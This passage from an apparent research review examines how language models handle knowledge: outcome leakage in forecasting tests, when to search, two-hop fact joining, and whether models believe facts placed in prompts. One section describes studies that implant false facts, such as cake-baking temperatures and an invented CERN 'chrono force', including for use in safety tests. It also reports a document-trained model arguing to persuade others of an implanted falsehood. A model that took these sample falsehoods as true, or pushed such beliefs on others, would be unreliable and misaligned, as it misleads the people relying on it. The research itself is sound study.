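A model asked to forecast a past event may have learned the outcome in training. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) avoids this by using only models whose training cutoffs precede the events. Telling a model to ignore later knowledge is less reliable. *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (2026) reports that models leak less of that knowledge when told to use only information available before a date than when told to assume that it is that date. Both instructions set the same limit and neither can remove a fact from the weights, but a direct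 prohibition seems to do more to stop the model from using it.

Search results can leak outcomes even with a date filter. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) reports pervasive leakage in filtered Google and DuckDuckGo searches for about 390 resolved questions. For instance, an updated article may keep its original date, or an old page may display links to current stories. The ranking of results can also hint at later events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a search for "jan 6" restricted to dates before 2020. One result explained how America's Electoral College works, which is relevant to that query only because of the events of 6 January 2021.

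The choice of questions can also give away the answer. Suppose researchers in 2026 collect resolved questions of the form "Will this happen by 2030?" A question resolves as yes once the event happens, but it can't resolve as no until 2030. Every such question they collect will therefore have the answer yes, and a model could exploit the pattern without knowing anything about the events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* recommends including only questions for which researchers could already have confirmed any possible answer.

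Researchers also look for leaks after the test. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) splits a model's stated reasons into separate claims, checks whether each was knowable on the forecast date, and estimates how much each claim influenced the prediction. Alur and colleagues estimated that 1.65% of their search results contained information from after the forecast date. When they recalculated the score as if the system had predicted 50% on every question with at least five suspect results, the score worsened only from 0.1159 to 0.1166. Their test on open markets could not leak outcomes because the events had not happened yet.

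Wang and colleagues had a separate model screen live web pages without seeing the question or the answer, and it withheld 16% of them. Their archive contained only pages captured before the forecast date, and searching only this archive produced about four fifths of the full gain. The test wasn't fully blind, because some of the questions came from writers who could see the outcomes. But answers leaked through search are unlikely to explain most of the improvement in either study.

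### Deciding when to search

A model with a search tool has to decide whether to use it. Wu and colleagues tested this by asking seven models to describe 500 people, places and other entities drawn from real chatbot conversations. Another language model checked the factual claims and gave each answer a score from 0 to 1. The last column of the table shows the average score each model would have received if it had searched only when searching turned out to help.

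| Model | Never searches | Always searches | Decides for itself (share searched) | Best choice in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.80 (56%) | 0.88 |
| Qwen3-30B-IT | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.82 (95%) | 0.87 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 (92%) | 0.85 |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 |
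| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.83 |

No model came close to its best possible score. Mistral never searched, although searching would have helped it considerably. Llama searched every time. GPT-5.5 searched about a third of the time and gained nothing on average, apparently because it searched on many of the wrong questions. The hindsight column somewhat exaggerates what better decisions about when to search could achieve, because it takes the higher of two scores for each question and some of the differences between them will be luck.

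Searching improves some answers and worsens others, so a model shouldn't search every time. GPT-OSS-120B gave a highly accurate description without help in 150 of the 500 cases, and searching made 32% of those descriptions worse. Searching improved 44% of the other 350.

One explanation is that models can partly detect when they need help but don't act on it. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) asked four small models each question ten times without tools. They counted a tool as necessary if the model got any of the ten answers wrong, which is a strict test. They then gave the models a calculator for arithmetic and a search tool for factual questions. The models either called a tool they didn't need or failed to call one they did need on 27 to 54% of the arithmetic problems and 31 to 42% of the factual questions.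 Qwen3-8B mostly called the calculator when it didn't need it, while Llama 3.2 3B mostly failed to call it when it did.

Cheng and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the models' hidden states, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. The classifiers could often predict whether the model needed a tool, though less well for factual questions than for arithmetic. Most mismatches between need and action occurred when the hidden states correctly indicated whether a tool was needed but the model acted otherwise.

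Wu and colleagues used a similar classifier to decide when to search. Mistral's score rose from 0.70 to 0.79, and GPT-OSS-120B's from 0.72 to 0.76. The models that already searched on nearly every question did not improve. Predicting whether a search would help was harder than predicting whether the model needed help, because a search's usefulness also depends on what it returns.

A classifier of this kind might not help the donor. The model's weights contain several small studies that favour the water tablets and nothing about the later trial, so its hidden states may show little sign that anything is missing. A rule to search whenever the evidence could have changed since the cutoff would deal with this case, but it would also cause many unnecessary searches. The model would still have to choose its queries. A search for recent trials of the tablets would find the new report, but it probably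 wouldn't reveal that the nursing programme had just lost half its staff unless the model also thought to ask about the staff.

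## Does longer reasoning add information or only use what the model has?

Longer reasoning can work out the consequences of information a model already has, but it adds no new evidence. With more time to reason, the donor's model might have identified the nursing programme's staffing as something to check, but it would still have had to look up how many staff had left.

Evidence about a fact is anything that would probably have been different if the fact had been different. For example, the trial report would probably have been different if the tablets had worked better. A consequence follows from facts the model already has. The nursing programme costs $20 per child and prevents 4 deaths per 1,000 children, so it costs $5,000 per death prevented. The donor may never have seen that last figure and may find it decisive, but it follows from the first two.

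### Information that a reasoner can use

Mutual information, the measure used in the data-processing inequality, does not increase when the model works out the $5,000. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, the source of the encrypted-text example, defines a measure that does.

Let V be the set of prediction methods that a reasoner can actually carry out. To score a method, take the probability it gave to the true value of an unknown Y, and average −log₂ of that probability over many cases. The lowest average that any method in V achieves is the remaining uncertainty. This is H_V(Y | X) when the reasoner has a text X, and H_V(Y | ∅) when it has none. The usable information in the text is the difference:

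*I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)*

Suppose the hospital's memo always names the right ward, but in a cipher the reader can't break. Without the memo, the reader's best estimate is 50% for each ward, which leaves one bit of uncertainty. The coded memo doesn't reduce that uncertainty, so its usable information is zero, although its mutual information with the coin toss is one bit. Decoding the memo removes the uncertainty and raises the usable information to one bit.

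The two measures are equal if V contains every possible method. If the text is independent of Y, the usable information is zero whatever V contains. If the memo's writer never learned the result of the toss, a reader who decoded it would still have only a 50% chance of guessing correctly. For a language model, V can represent the answers it can reach immediately, and written reasoning then corresponds to the decoding.

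### Joining two facts

Written reasoning makes a clear difference when an answer depends on two facts that a model learned separately. "Who is the spouse of the performer of 'Imagine'?" is a two-hop question, because it takes one step to reach John Lennon and another to reach Yoko Ono. A model that writes out its reasoning can take the steps in turn:

1. It recalls from its weights that John Lennon performed "Imagine", and writes his name.
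2. The name is now in the context, so the model can look up his spouse as if the user had asked about Lennon directly.
3. It recalls Yoko Ono and gives her name as the answer.

A model that answers immediately has to make both look-ups in a single pass through its layers, the successive stages of computation that produce each token. The pass runs in one direction, so if the layers that hold the second fact come before those that hold the first, the model identifies Lennon too late to look up his spouse.

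Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, tested this with invented facts. They trained four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, on statements such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", always in separate documents, and then asked where Russ's spouse was born. For 450 of the 693 pairs of facts, the training data also contained the combined question and its answer, so that the models could learn to join facts. They tested the models on the other 243 pairs. The models had learned the single facts and could usually join them by writing out the steps, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

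Training the first facts into the early layers and the second facts into the later ones did not help, so the order of the layers can't be the whole explanation. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (2024) supports this conclusion by proving that, in the simplest two-step case, a model that learns A → B and B → C separately does not learn to go directly from A to C.

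Balesni and colleagues also found exceptions. Llama 3 8B could combine some pairs of facts without written steps if both facts had appeared in the same training document, or if both were in the prompt among ten irrelevant pairs. When only one of the facts was invented, it answered about 20% of questions correctly, compared with almost none when both were. For example, after learning that a fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen liked the programming language Scala best, it could sometimes say who created her favourite language. Models can therefore do some two-step reasoning without writing out the steps, but not reliably.

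### Facts in the prompt and facts in the weights

Newer and larger models still join facts from the prompt much better than facts from their weights. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested open models with reasoning turned off on questions such as "In what year was the director of Jaws born?" In one condition, the model had to recall every fact, and the researchers used only chains of facts that it could recall individually. In another, the facts were in the prompt under invented names, mixed with 16 decoy chains.

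DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron answered every two-fact question correctly when the facts were in the prompt, but only 37 to 64% when they had to recall the facts from their weights. When they had to recall four or more facts, they answered at most 12% correctly. Longer chains were also hard when the facts were in the prompt, and Kimi's accuracy fell from 99% with three facts to 29% with six. The models did best on the longest chains when the prompt gave the facts under their real names, which let them use both the prompt and their weights to answer 36 to 71% of six-fact questions correctly.

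A model can fail even when the prompt contains all the information it needs. In a second test, Detkov and colleagues listed all the connections in a random network. The same three models could almost always name a direct neighbour of a given point, but they could name a point exactly two steps away only 9 to 40% of the time. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports failure on an even simpler task, in models trained for the study on up to a trillion tokens. The prompt gave three people's birth years, said who was born in the same year as whom, and asked for a birth year that took two steps to find. Guessing would score 33.3%. The best models, with 8 billion parameters, scored about 50%, and most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when the prompt contained 500 tokens of background text.

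### Why separately learned facts fail to join

Balesni and colleagues suggested that a model learns "Hay" in one form as a word to produce when asked about Russ's spouse, and in another as a word to read when asked about Hay's birthplace. The first form may not work as a starting point for the second look-up. Writing the name out solves the problem, because the model then reads it like any other word.

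Experiments in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) support this account. Shi fine-tuned (further trained) three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on false facts, such as a person's new country of citizenship. The models could state the new fact 97 to 100% of the time. When asked for that country's head of state, or a similar second fact, without writing out steps, they were right about 30% of the time and often answered as if nothing had changed. With their original knowledge, they had answered 51 to 55% of such questions correctly.

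Shi then looked at the hidden state a model computes for a phrase such as "her country". Fine-tuning had not moved this state any closer to the model's representation of the new country. When Shi replaced it with the hidden state the model forms on reading the new country's name, Qwen2.5's accuracy on one version of the questions rose from between 21 and 28% to about 55%. The second look-up had been working, but on the wrong country. A training method that makes the two representations match raised Qwen2.5's accuracy on the full set of questions to 71%. Some of the failure therefore comes from how training stores facts, and better training could reduce the need for written steps.

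Two studies of small models that researchers trained from scratch show how much depends on the training data:

- Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found that an eight-layer model could join facts only if it had already met the second fact as the second step of some other combination. Its lower layers identified the linking item correctly, but its upper layers had mostly learned to output items, and could not reason from them. Sending the hidden states through the same layers a second time largely solved the problem. Written reasoning does something similar when it returns a word to the first layer.
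- Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, trained small models on biographies of 100,000 invented people. The models answered about 97% of single-fact questions and almost no two-hop questions. Adding text that combined facts about some of the people raised two-hop accuracy for those people to as much as 76%, but it stayed near zero for everyone else.

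These results suggest that if a company fine-tuned the donor's model on the result of the tablet trial, the model might recite the result correctly and still recommend the tablets when the donor asked where to give. The model should use the trial result in its recommendation more reliably if the report is in the prompt and the model can write out its reasoning.

### Recalling a single fact

Reasoning also helps with questions that need only one fact, such as where the band Oasis played their first show. In the Wikipedia tests described earlier, Calderon and colleagues found that the leading models had to reason first to recall 10 to 20% of the facts. Reasoning helped most where immediate recall was weakest. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20.1 percentage points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones. GPT-5 gained 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones.

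A single-fact question has no steps to work through, so this benefit needs another explanation. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) identifies two mechanisms. Each extra token gives the model more computation before it answers, which helps whatever the token is. Writing down related facts also makes the answer easier to retrieve, much as recalling a band's home city and early members might help someone remember the name of a venue. Accuracy improved further when the researchers favoured reasoning without false statements, so the content of the reasoning matters as well as its length.

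An instruction can slightly increase this benefit. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that adding "think step-by-step" raised GPT-OSS-20B's scores on two sets of closed-book questions by 1.1 and 1.3 percentage points, even though the model already reasons before answering. The same phrase did not help on mathematics, perhaps because training had already taught the models to reason well about it.

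### When extra reasoning does not help

If a fact is in neither a model's weights nor its context, the model can only guess, and longer reasoning may lead it to guess more often. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) tested 14 reasoning models on closed-book questions, varying how much they reasoned. For most models, more reasoning did not consistently improve accuracy or reduce hallucinations (false answers presented as fact). GPT-5 mini hallucinated more when it reasoned for longer, largely because it tried to answer more of the questions.

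Accuracy and hallucinations can rise together. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions, gets 45 right and declines the other 40. After longer reasoning, it answers 20 more and gets 4 of them right. Its accuracy over all 100 questions rises from 45% to 49%, but its false answers rise from 15 to 31. A donor who acts on every answer might be better off with the shorter reasoning.

These findings are compatible with the gains in recall, which were measured mostly by comparing some reasoning with none. The first few hundred tokens of reasoning may recover most of what a model can recall, and later ones may add little. There is less evidence that more reasoning lowers accuracy on factual questions. The closest case so far is the forecasting prompt that asked for Bayesian reasoning and made the Brier score worse, but that prompt dictated a method as well as asking for more thought.

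Longer reasoning can also build on an error without correcting it. If the donor's model starts from the old estimate that the tablets prevent 6 deaths per 1,000 children, it can calculate a cost of about $3,300 per death prevented, compare this with $5,000 for the nurses, and discuss how many more children the donor could save by giving every year. The arithmetic is correct, but on the new trial's figure the tablets cost $20,000 per death prevented, so the mistake affects every later step. A model may catch an error that contradicts something else it has stored, but here its stored studies all agree with the old estimate.

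### Thinking modes and moral verdicts

Many models now have an instant mode, with little or no reasoning, and a thinking mode, where they reason before answering. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) compared the two on 100 moral scenarios, on topics such as runaway trolleys and gene editing. Five models each judged every scenario three times in each mode, and the study took the majority verdict as the model's answer. The models also chose a label for the ethical framework behind their answer, such as utilitarian or deontological (based on duties and rules).

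| Model | Mean reasoning tokens | Verdicts changed | Framework labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2,639 | 9% | 15% |

Reasoning changed the framework label more often than the verdict in every model. Some of the changed verdicts are probably noise, since a model's three answers within one mode disagreed on up to 7 of the 100 scenarios. The labels may not reflect how a model reached its verdict. Madur searched the reasoning for words typical of each framework, and in the cases that contained such words, the dominant framework matched GPT-5.5's label only 58% of the time.

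All five models gave the same verdict in instant mode on 79 scenarios. On the other 21, an average of 5.4 of the ten pairs of models agreed in instant mode and 6.7 in thinking mode. Agreement rose on 10 of these scenarios, fell on 4 and stayed the same on 7. The increase is statistically significant on its own (p = 0.026), but not after correcting for the roughly 20 comparisons Madur made.

Madur's selection of the 21 scenarios is a further problem, because they were the ones on which the models had disagreed in instant mode. Some of that disagreement will have been random, so part of it would disappear in any second round of answers, even without reasoning. On the 79 unanimous scenarios, agreement could only fall, and it did on four. A second run in instant mode would have shown how much change to expect from chance.

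The scenarios have no correct answers, and Madur wrote them alone, without a panel of ethicists to check them. The length of the "thinking" also varied widely across the five models, from an average of 33 tokens for Claude, about a sentence or two, to 2,639 for Qwen. Comparing the models therefore mixes the effect of reasoning with the effect of its length.

Reasoning seemed to make some models more consistent, which is one of the traits of Firth's observer. In ten cases, Madur varied only personal details such as nationality, religion or age. With reasoning, DeepSeek gave mixed verdicts in one case instead of three, and GPT-5.5 and Qwen each did so in one instead of two. Claude and Gemini each gave mixed verdicts in one case both with and without reasoning. These numbers are small, but reasoning could plausibly make a model more consistent without giving it new facts.

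### Why agreement does not show better information

Other studies compare models' moral judgements with people's. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, used the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected 40 million decisions about whom a driverless car should spare in a crash. For each of 75 model configurations, Takemoto measured how strongly nine factors, such as age and the number of people, influenced its choices. The distance from human preferences was:

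*D = √ Σ (mᵢ − hᵢ)²*

Here mᵢ is the influence of factor i on the model's choices, and hᵢ is its influence on people's. The distance between models and people was about 21% smaller for each tenfold increase in model size. It was also smaller for models that reasoned at length, and this difference was greater among smaller models.

In *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models*, Chakraborty, Wang and Jurgens (2025) scored 12 open models against the labels in four moral datasets. Models from every family scored higher when they reasoned before choosing a label. Some of the largest gains came from a prompt that combined a list of basic human values with care ethics, a theory centred on empathy and duties within relationships. That prompt added no facts about the cases. It may have helped the models use the facts they had or steered them towards the values behind the labels, and the scores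 can't show which.

None of these studies shows that reasoning made a model better informed, because each scenario supplied the same facts whether or not the model reasoned. The Moral Machine's nine factors also include social status and physical fitness, so a model can move closer to people's judgments by giving a stranger's status as much weight as they do, even if a fully informed person would give it none.

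Agreement between models is weak evidence too. Models learn from overlapping text, so they can share a mistake that independent witnesses would be unlikely to share. Madur notes that the training data for all five models almost certainly included the classic trolley problems. Agreement can also fall when an answer improves. Suppose five models with the same cutoff all advise the donor to fund the tablets, so that all ten pairs agree. If one of them then receives the trial report and correctly switches to the nurses, only six pairs still agree.

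## Does a model believe the information placed in its prompt?

A model that reads the tablet trial and then recommends the nurses may have accepted the trial's result, or it may be answering as if the result were true without accepting it. In experiments, models apply facts from their prompts even in tasks that never mention those facts, but they often give them up when someone objects. Most of this evidence comes from false facts, however, and a good adviser should give up a false fact when someone objects to it.

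If a model only goes along with the documents it retrieves, then retrieval produces a kind of portrayed knowledge, as an idealization instruction does, although the content is accurate when the documents are. The donor might not notice this in a single exchange, but the problem would appear if the donor asked a related question without mentioning the trial, or disputed the trial's result.

### Three tests of belief depth

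Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, introduced the idea of belief depth. They implanted false facts in a model and tested the depth of its belief in three ways:

- **Use in related tasks.** One false fact was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the normal temperature is 350°F. The researchers asked for code for a smart oven, for safety rules in a commercial bakery, and for a rough estimate of what bakeries spend on maintaining their ovens. None of these requests mentioned the false fact.
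- **Resistance to challenge.** They told the model that it had just learned something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the fact, and had a second model argue against the fact over four turns.
- **Internal representation.** They trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to tell true statements from false ones using the model's hidden states. They then checked how the probes classified the implanted facts.

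They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. The facts fell into four classes:

| Class | Example of a false fact |
|---|---|
| Egregious | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV tour in 2022 |
| After the cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 |

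Slocum and colleagues compared three ways of implanting a fact. For prompting, Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 system prompts that were as convincing as possible, and the researchers used the most effective one. For direct editing, they used AlphaEdit, a method that changes the weights linking a subject to a particular claim. For the third method, they generated 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated the fact as true, and trained the model on these and an equal number of ordinary web pages.

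Direct editing did poorly throughout, often implanting one aspect of a fact without the rest. Prompting and document training both led the model to use the fact in related tasks, though egregious facts were harder to implant.

When told to think from first principles, the prompted model returned to the truth much more often than the document-trained model. It also often abandoned the false fact during the debate, while the document-trained model usually kept it and sometimes tried to persuade its opponent. But the document-trained model was inconsistent about egregiously false facts. After training on the false law of gravity, it used the law to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text.

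The probes gave a less clear result. Probes trained on general knowledge classified most of the false facts as true, whether the facts came from a prompt or from document training. In a stricter test on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers trained probes on a mix of implanted falsehoods, implanted truths and ordinary facts. These probes identified most of the falsehoods. They missed only document-trained facts from the two most plausible classes, including all those dated after the cutoff.

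Slocum and colleagues conclude that the prompted model "knows" the statements are false. The challenge tests support this better than the probes do. Slocum and colleagues note that a probe may separate two groups of statements for reasons unrelated to disbelief, and they found that one of the stricter probes was responding partly to signs of hypothetical scenarios and partly to how normal the text was.

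In another experiment, Slocum and colleagues told the model to pretend that a fact was true. It answered direct questions consistently with the fact, but did badly when they also told it to scrutinize its reasoning. Prompts meant to convince the model that the fact was true produced much the same pattern. This similarity is the study's best evidence that a supplied fact can produce portrayed knowledge.

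### When a model names the prompt as its source

In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) applied a stricter standard. They placed a false sentence in the system prompt, inside a tag labelled "facts", and questioned the model about it. A response counted as belief only if it agreed with the sentence and never mentioned the tag or the prompt, even in its reasoning. On simple questions, Qwen3-8B met this standard at a rate of 0.09 before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning it on documents about 10,000 other false facts, each document preceded by its fact in the tag, raised the rate on unseen facts to 0.86.

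The rate of 0.09 counts two kinds of response as failures, those that reject the fact and those that follow it but name the source. A separate check on 80 facts distinguishes them. The untrained model rejected the fact or gave an unclear answer in 70% of responses. It followed the fact in the other 30%, and most of those named the source. Only 8% of all responses followed the fact without naming the source. In the main tests, which covered related tasks and rough estimates, the model nearly always named the prompt when it followed the fact.

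Sutradhar and Roger want a way to make models hold false beliefs during safety tests, so they count it as a failure when a model mentions the prompt. But mentioning the prompt is helpful when a model gives advice. If the model writes "the trial report you pasted found that the tablets prevent one death per 1,000 children", a donor knows where the figure came from and can check it. If it gives only the figure, the donor might think that many sources support it. Naming a source is also compatible with believing it, since a person who believes what a newspaper reported can still say which newspaper it was.

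In the push-back test, the user asked whether the supplied sentence was accurate, then twice replied that reliable sources contradicted it. The untrained model still asserted the fact at the end of 0.6% of conversations, compared with about half for the trained models. This seems to show that the untrained model's belief was extremely weak. But a conversation counted only if the model had also asserted the fact in its first answer. The opening question invited it to reject the fact immediately, so the 0.6% can't show how often the model accepted a fact and then backed down.

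They also used a Jacobian lens, which translates a hidden state from the middle of the model into the words it makes more likely. They counted words such as "false" and "wrong" among the ten most likely words just after Qwen3-8B had read the supplied sentence. The average count was 0.534 for false facts and 0.007 for true ones. The model therefore registered the false facts as false before anyone asked about them, and it didn't register true facts that way just because they were in a prompt. Many of the true facts were probably already in the model's weights, though, so this result is weaker evidence about true facts the model can't check.

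### What changes when the fact is true

Retrieval is supposed to supply true facts, and a model that weighs evidence sensibly should treat these differently from implausible false claims. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model gives a false claim about baking a 0.1% chance of being true and a plausible new event a 30% chance. Its prompt states both, and the model assumes that a statement is 100 times more likely to appear there if it is true than if it is false. The baking claim's probability then rises to 9%, and the event's to 98%.

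A user then objects to both, and the model assumes that an objection is three times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true. Its confidence falls to 3% for the baking claim and 93% for the event. The model has treated the two statements the same way, but it would fail the challenge test on the first and pass it on the second. Giving up an implausible fact under pressure is therefore not a sign that a model fails to believe what it reads, though giving up a well-supported true fact because someone objected without evidence would be.

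The challenges in Slocum and colleagues' experiments also gave the prompted model conflicting instructions. One part of the prompt was meant to convince it of the fact, and another instructed it to answer from common sense. An obedient model might follow the second instruction without having any view about the fact. The document-trained model had no such conflict in its prompt, because its training had put the fact in its weights. Some of the difference between the two methods could therefore be due to the prompted model's obedience.

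One of their results is less favourable to retrieval. In a variation on the prompting method, they pasted a detailed description of a world where the fact was true into the system prompt. This worked less well on every measure than the prompts Claude had written to persuade. A retrieval system also pastes in text without adapting it to persuade the model. But a trial report includes its methods and figures, which might make it more convincing than a description of an imaginary world.

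### Facts from after the cutoff

False facts dated after the cutoff more closely resemble retrieved news, because the model has no memory of the event to contradict them, but they are also hard to interpret. Slocum and colleagues made theirs by denying surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad government in Syria. These claims seemed plausible to the model before the researchers implanted them, so its agreement with them is weak evidence that implanting worked. On open-ended questions about these events, the original model also declined to answer about half the time because the events came after its cutoff, and the researchers left those refusals out of the scores.

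Sutradhar and Roger's after-cutoff facts have the opposite problem. Dating a claim after the model's training cutoff removes one source of contrary evidence but may leave many others. One of their facts is that the physics laboratory CERN discovered a "chrono force" in March 2026. The model's training data doesn't cover that month, but it includes a lot of physics that makes the claim improbable. Another, that Jupiter's Great Red Spot disappeared in December 2026, conflicts with centuries of observations.

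Even after fine-tuning, Sutradhar and Roger's models still named the prompt as their source more often for after-cutoff facts than for other facts. Sutradhar and Roger explain that the model has no earlier knowledge of the events, so it attributes the fact, accurately, to the text it was given. The trained models were also relatively weak at defending after-cutoff facts against challenges. This is harder to dismiss as a sign of disbelief, but the models had only a single unsourced sentence to rely on, and the user in the push-back test claimed to have checked authoritative references.

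Studies that teach models unfamiliar information find prompts more effective. *New News* (2025) tests how well models work out the consequences of invented but plausible news, such as a new discovery. It reports that they do this very well when the news is in the prompt, but that fine-tuning them to reason from the same news is much harder. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites earlier research in which models generalized substantially better from facts in the prompt than from fine-tuning when they had to reverse a statement or complete a syllogism.

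These findings seem to conflict with the success of document training, which probably works because the documents are numerous and varied. Slocum and colleagues found that a false belief usually emerged only after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents. Training on paraphrases of one description taught the model to answer direct questions about a fact, but training on varied documents made it much better at applying the fact elsewhere. Few organizations would generate thousands of documents every time a new trial came out, so it is more practical to put a single report in the prompt.

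Applying news correctly corresponds only to the first test of belief depth. A full test for the donor's purposes would supply true, unfamiliar facts in realistic documents and then challenge the model, sometimes with an unsupported objection and sometimes with real contrary evidence. A model with the right kind of belief would change its answer only in response to the evidence.

### How much evidence a belief is worth

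How far a model should change its answer depends on how much evidence it already has. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, separate a belief's content, which is what it predicts now, from its weight, which is the number of new observations it is worth. They used coin tosses, where the correct answer is easy to calculate. Someone who starts with no view about a coin and sees *k* heads in *n* tosses should give the next toss this probability of heads:

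*p = (k + 1) / (n + 2)*

One head in two tosses and 20 heads in 40 both give an estimated 50% chance of heads. These two beliefs have the same content but different weights, so if the next toss is heads, the first estimate rises to 60% and the second only to 51%.

To measure weight in a model, Li and colleagues varied the share of heads in the old evidence, π, and in *m* new tosses, κ. They then fitted the model's new estimate to both:

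*p = c + aπ + Sκ, with weight w = m × a / S*

Here *a* is the influence the old evidence still has on the estimate, and *S* is the influence of the new evidence. If 16 new tosses have a quarter of the old evidence's influence, the old evidence is worth 64 tosses.

The researchers gave nine open models, with 8 to 397 billion parameters, the same 64 tosses in two forms, a list of every outcome in order and a summary of the number of heads and tails. A perfect reasoner would give either form a weight of 64. The table shows the weights for five of the larger models under two questions, one about how many heads to expect in the next 100 tosses and one about the probability that the next toss would be heads. The choice of question should make no difference to the weight either.

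| Model | Record, next 100 | Summary, next 100 | Record, next toss | Summary, next toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 28 | 37 | 23 | 21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

Across all nine models, the record was worth between 20 and 53 tosses and the summary between 9 and 151. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest. In a more direct check, Li and colleagues selected records and summaries that had led a model to almost the same estimate, then added the same 16 tosses to each. The estimates moved apart in five of the six models they checked. The summary's estimate moved further in four of these, and the record's moved further in Qwen3.8-27B.

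The errors almost disappeared when models reasoned in writing. Qwen3.8-27B, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.5-122B wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total. They then treated the 64 tosses as worth 58 to 67 tosses, whether the prompt gave a summary or a record. When a model miscounted, its answer followed the miscount. Among commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both forms a weight near 64, although Claude always reasons before answering. GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight it gave the record.

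Li and colleagues suggest that the models reread the text each time they answer and recover what they can of the evidence's weight, rather than keeping a running count. A summary makes the proportion of heads easy to find, and a model that answers directly may use that proportion but ignore the total. If the model writes out the counts before answering, the total becomes part of the calculation.

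The experiments did not include retrieval, and trials of health programmes are more complicated than coins. But retrieval systems often pass summaries to the model, as the early forecasting system did, so similar errors could affect the donor. Suppose the small studies of the water tablets covered 2,000 children and the new trial covered 20,000. Pooling them by size gives about 1.5 deaths prevented per 1,000 children. A model that gave the small studies twice the weight of the trial would arrive at 4.3, more than the nurses' 4, and would still recommend the tablets. It could make this mistake while quoting both results correctly and defending them against every objection. Asking it to write out the number of children in each study before answering would be an easy precaution.

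### Otto's notebook

*The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) argues that looking something up can be part of believing it. This is relevant to a model that rereads its evidence each time it answers, because some people would say that such a model looks facts up and doesn't believe them. In the paper's example, Inga wants to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes useful information in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address in it and goes to 53rd Street too.

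Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened his notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. They reject the possible objection that Otto believed only that the address was in his notebook. In their view, this adds a needless step to the explanation of everything he does, just as it would be needless to explain Inga's walk to the museum by her beliefs about her own memory.

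Not every written record qualifies. Clark and Chalmers set four conditions, which Otto's notebook meets:

1. It is a constant in his life, and he rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant.
2. He can get at the information easily.
3. He automatically endorses what he finds there.
4. He consciously endorsed the information in the past, which is why it is in the notebook.

A freshly retrieved trial report meets the second condition and clearly fails the fourth, since the model has never seen it before. It is constant only while it stays in the context. Whether the model automatically endorses it depends on the content, as the experiments with false facts show. A permanent collection of documents that the model checked before adding and consults for every question would come much closer to meeting the conditions.

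However, automatic endorsement is a strange requirement for an adviser. *The Inga-Otto Thought Experiment* describes Dotto, an imaginary man who never trusts the names that come to mind when he sees people's faces, although they are always right. His memories would fail the third condition even though they are inside his head. A model that automatically endorsed every document would meet the condition, but it would also accept false documents.

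The main reply is that a belief must be part of a system that updates related beliefs when one of them changes, and notebooks aren't part of such a system. *Patrolling the mind's boundaries* describes Waldo, who has a milder memory problem than Otto and writes down only some of what he learns. His notebook gives the museum's address. He later hears that builders have torn the museum down, and he remembers this without writing it down. If he also remembered that the museum's café made good coffee, he would immediately stop thinking that he could get coffee there, but the sentence in his notebook stays the same. Otto could even have the address on page 10 and the demolition on page 20, with nothing to connect the two.

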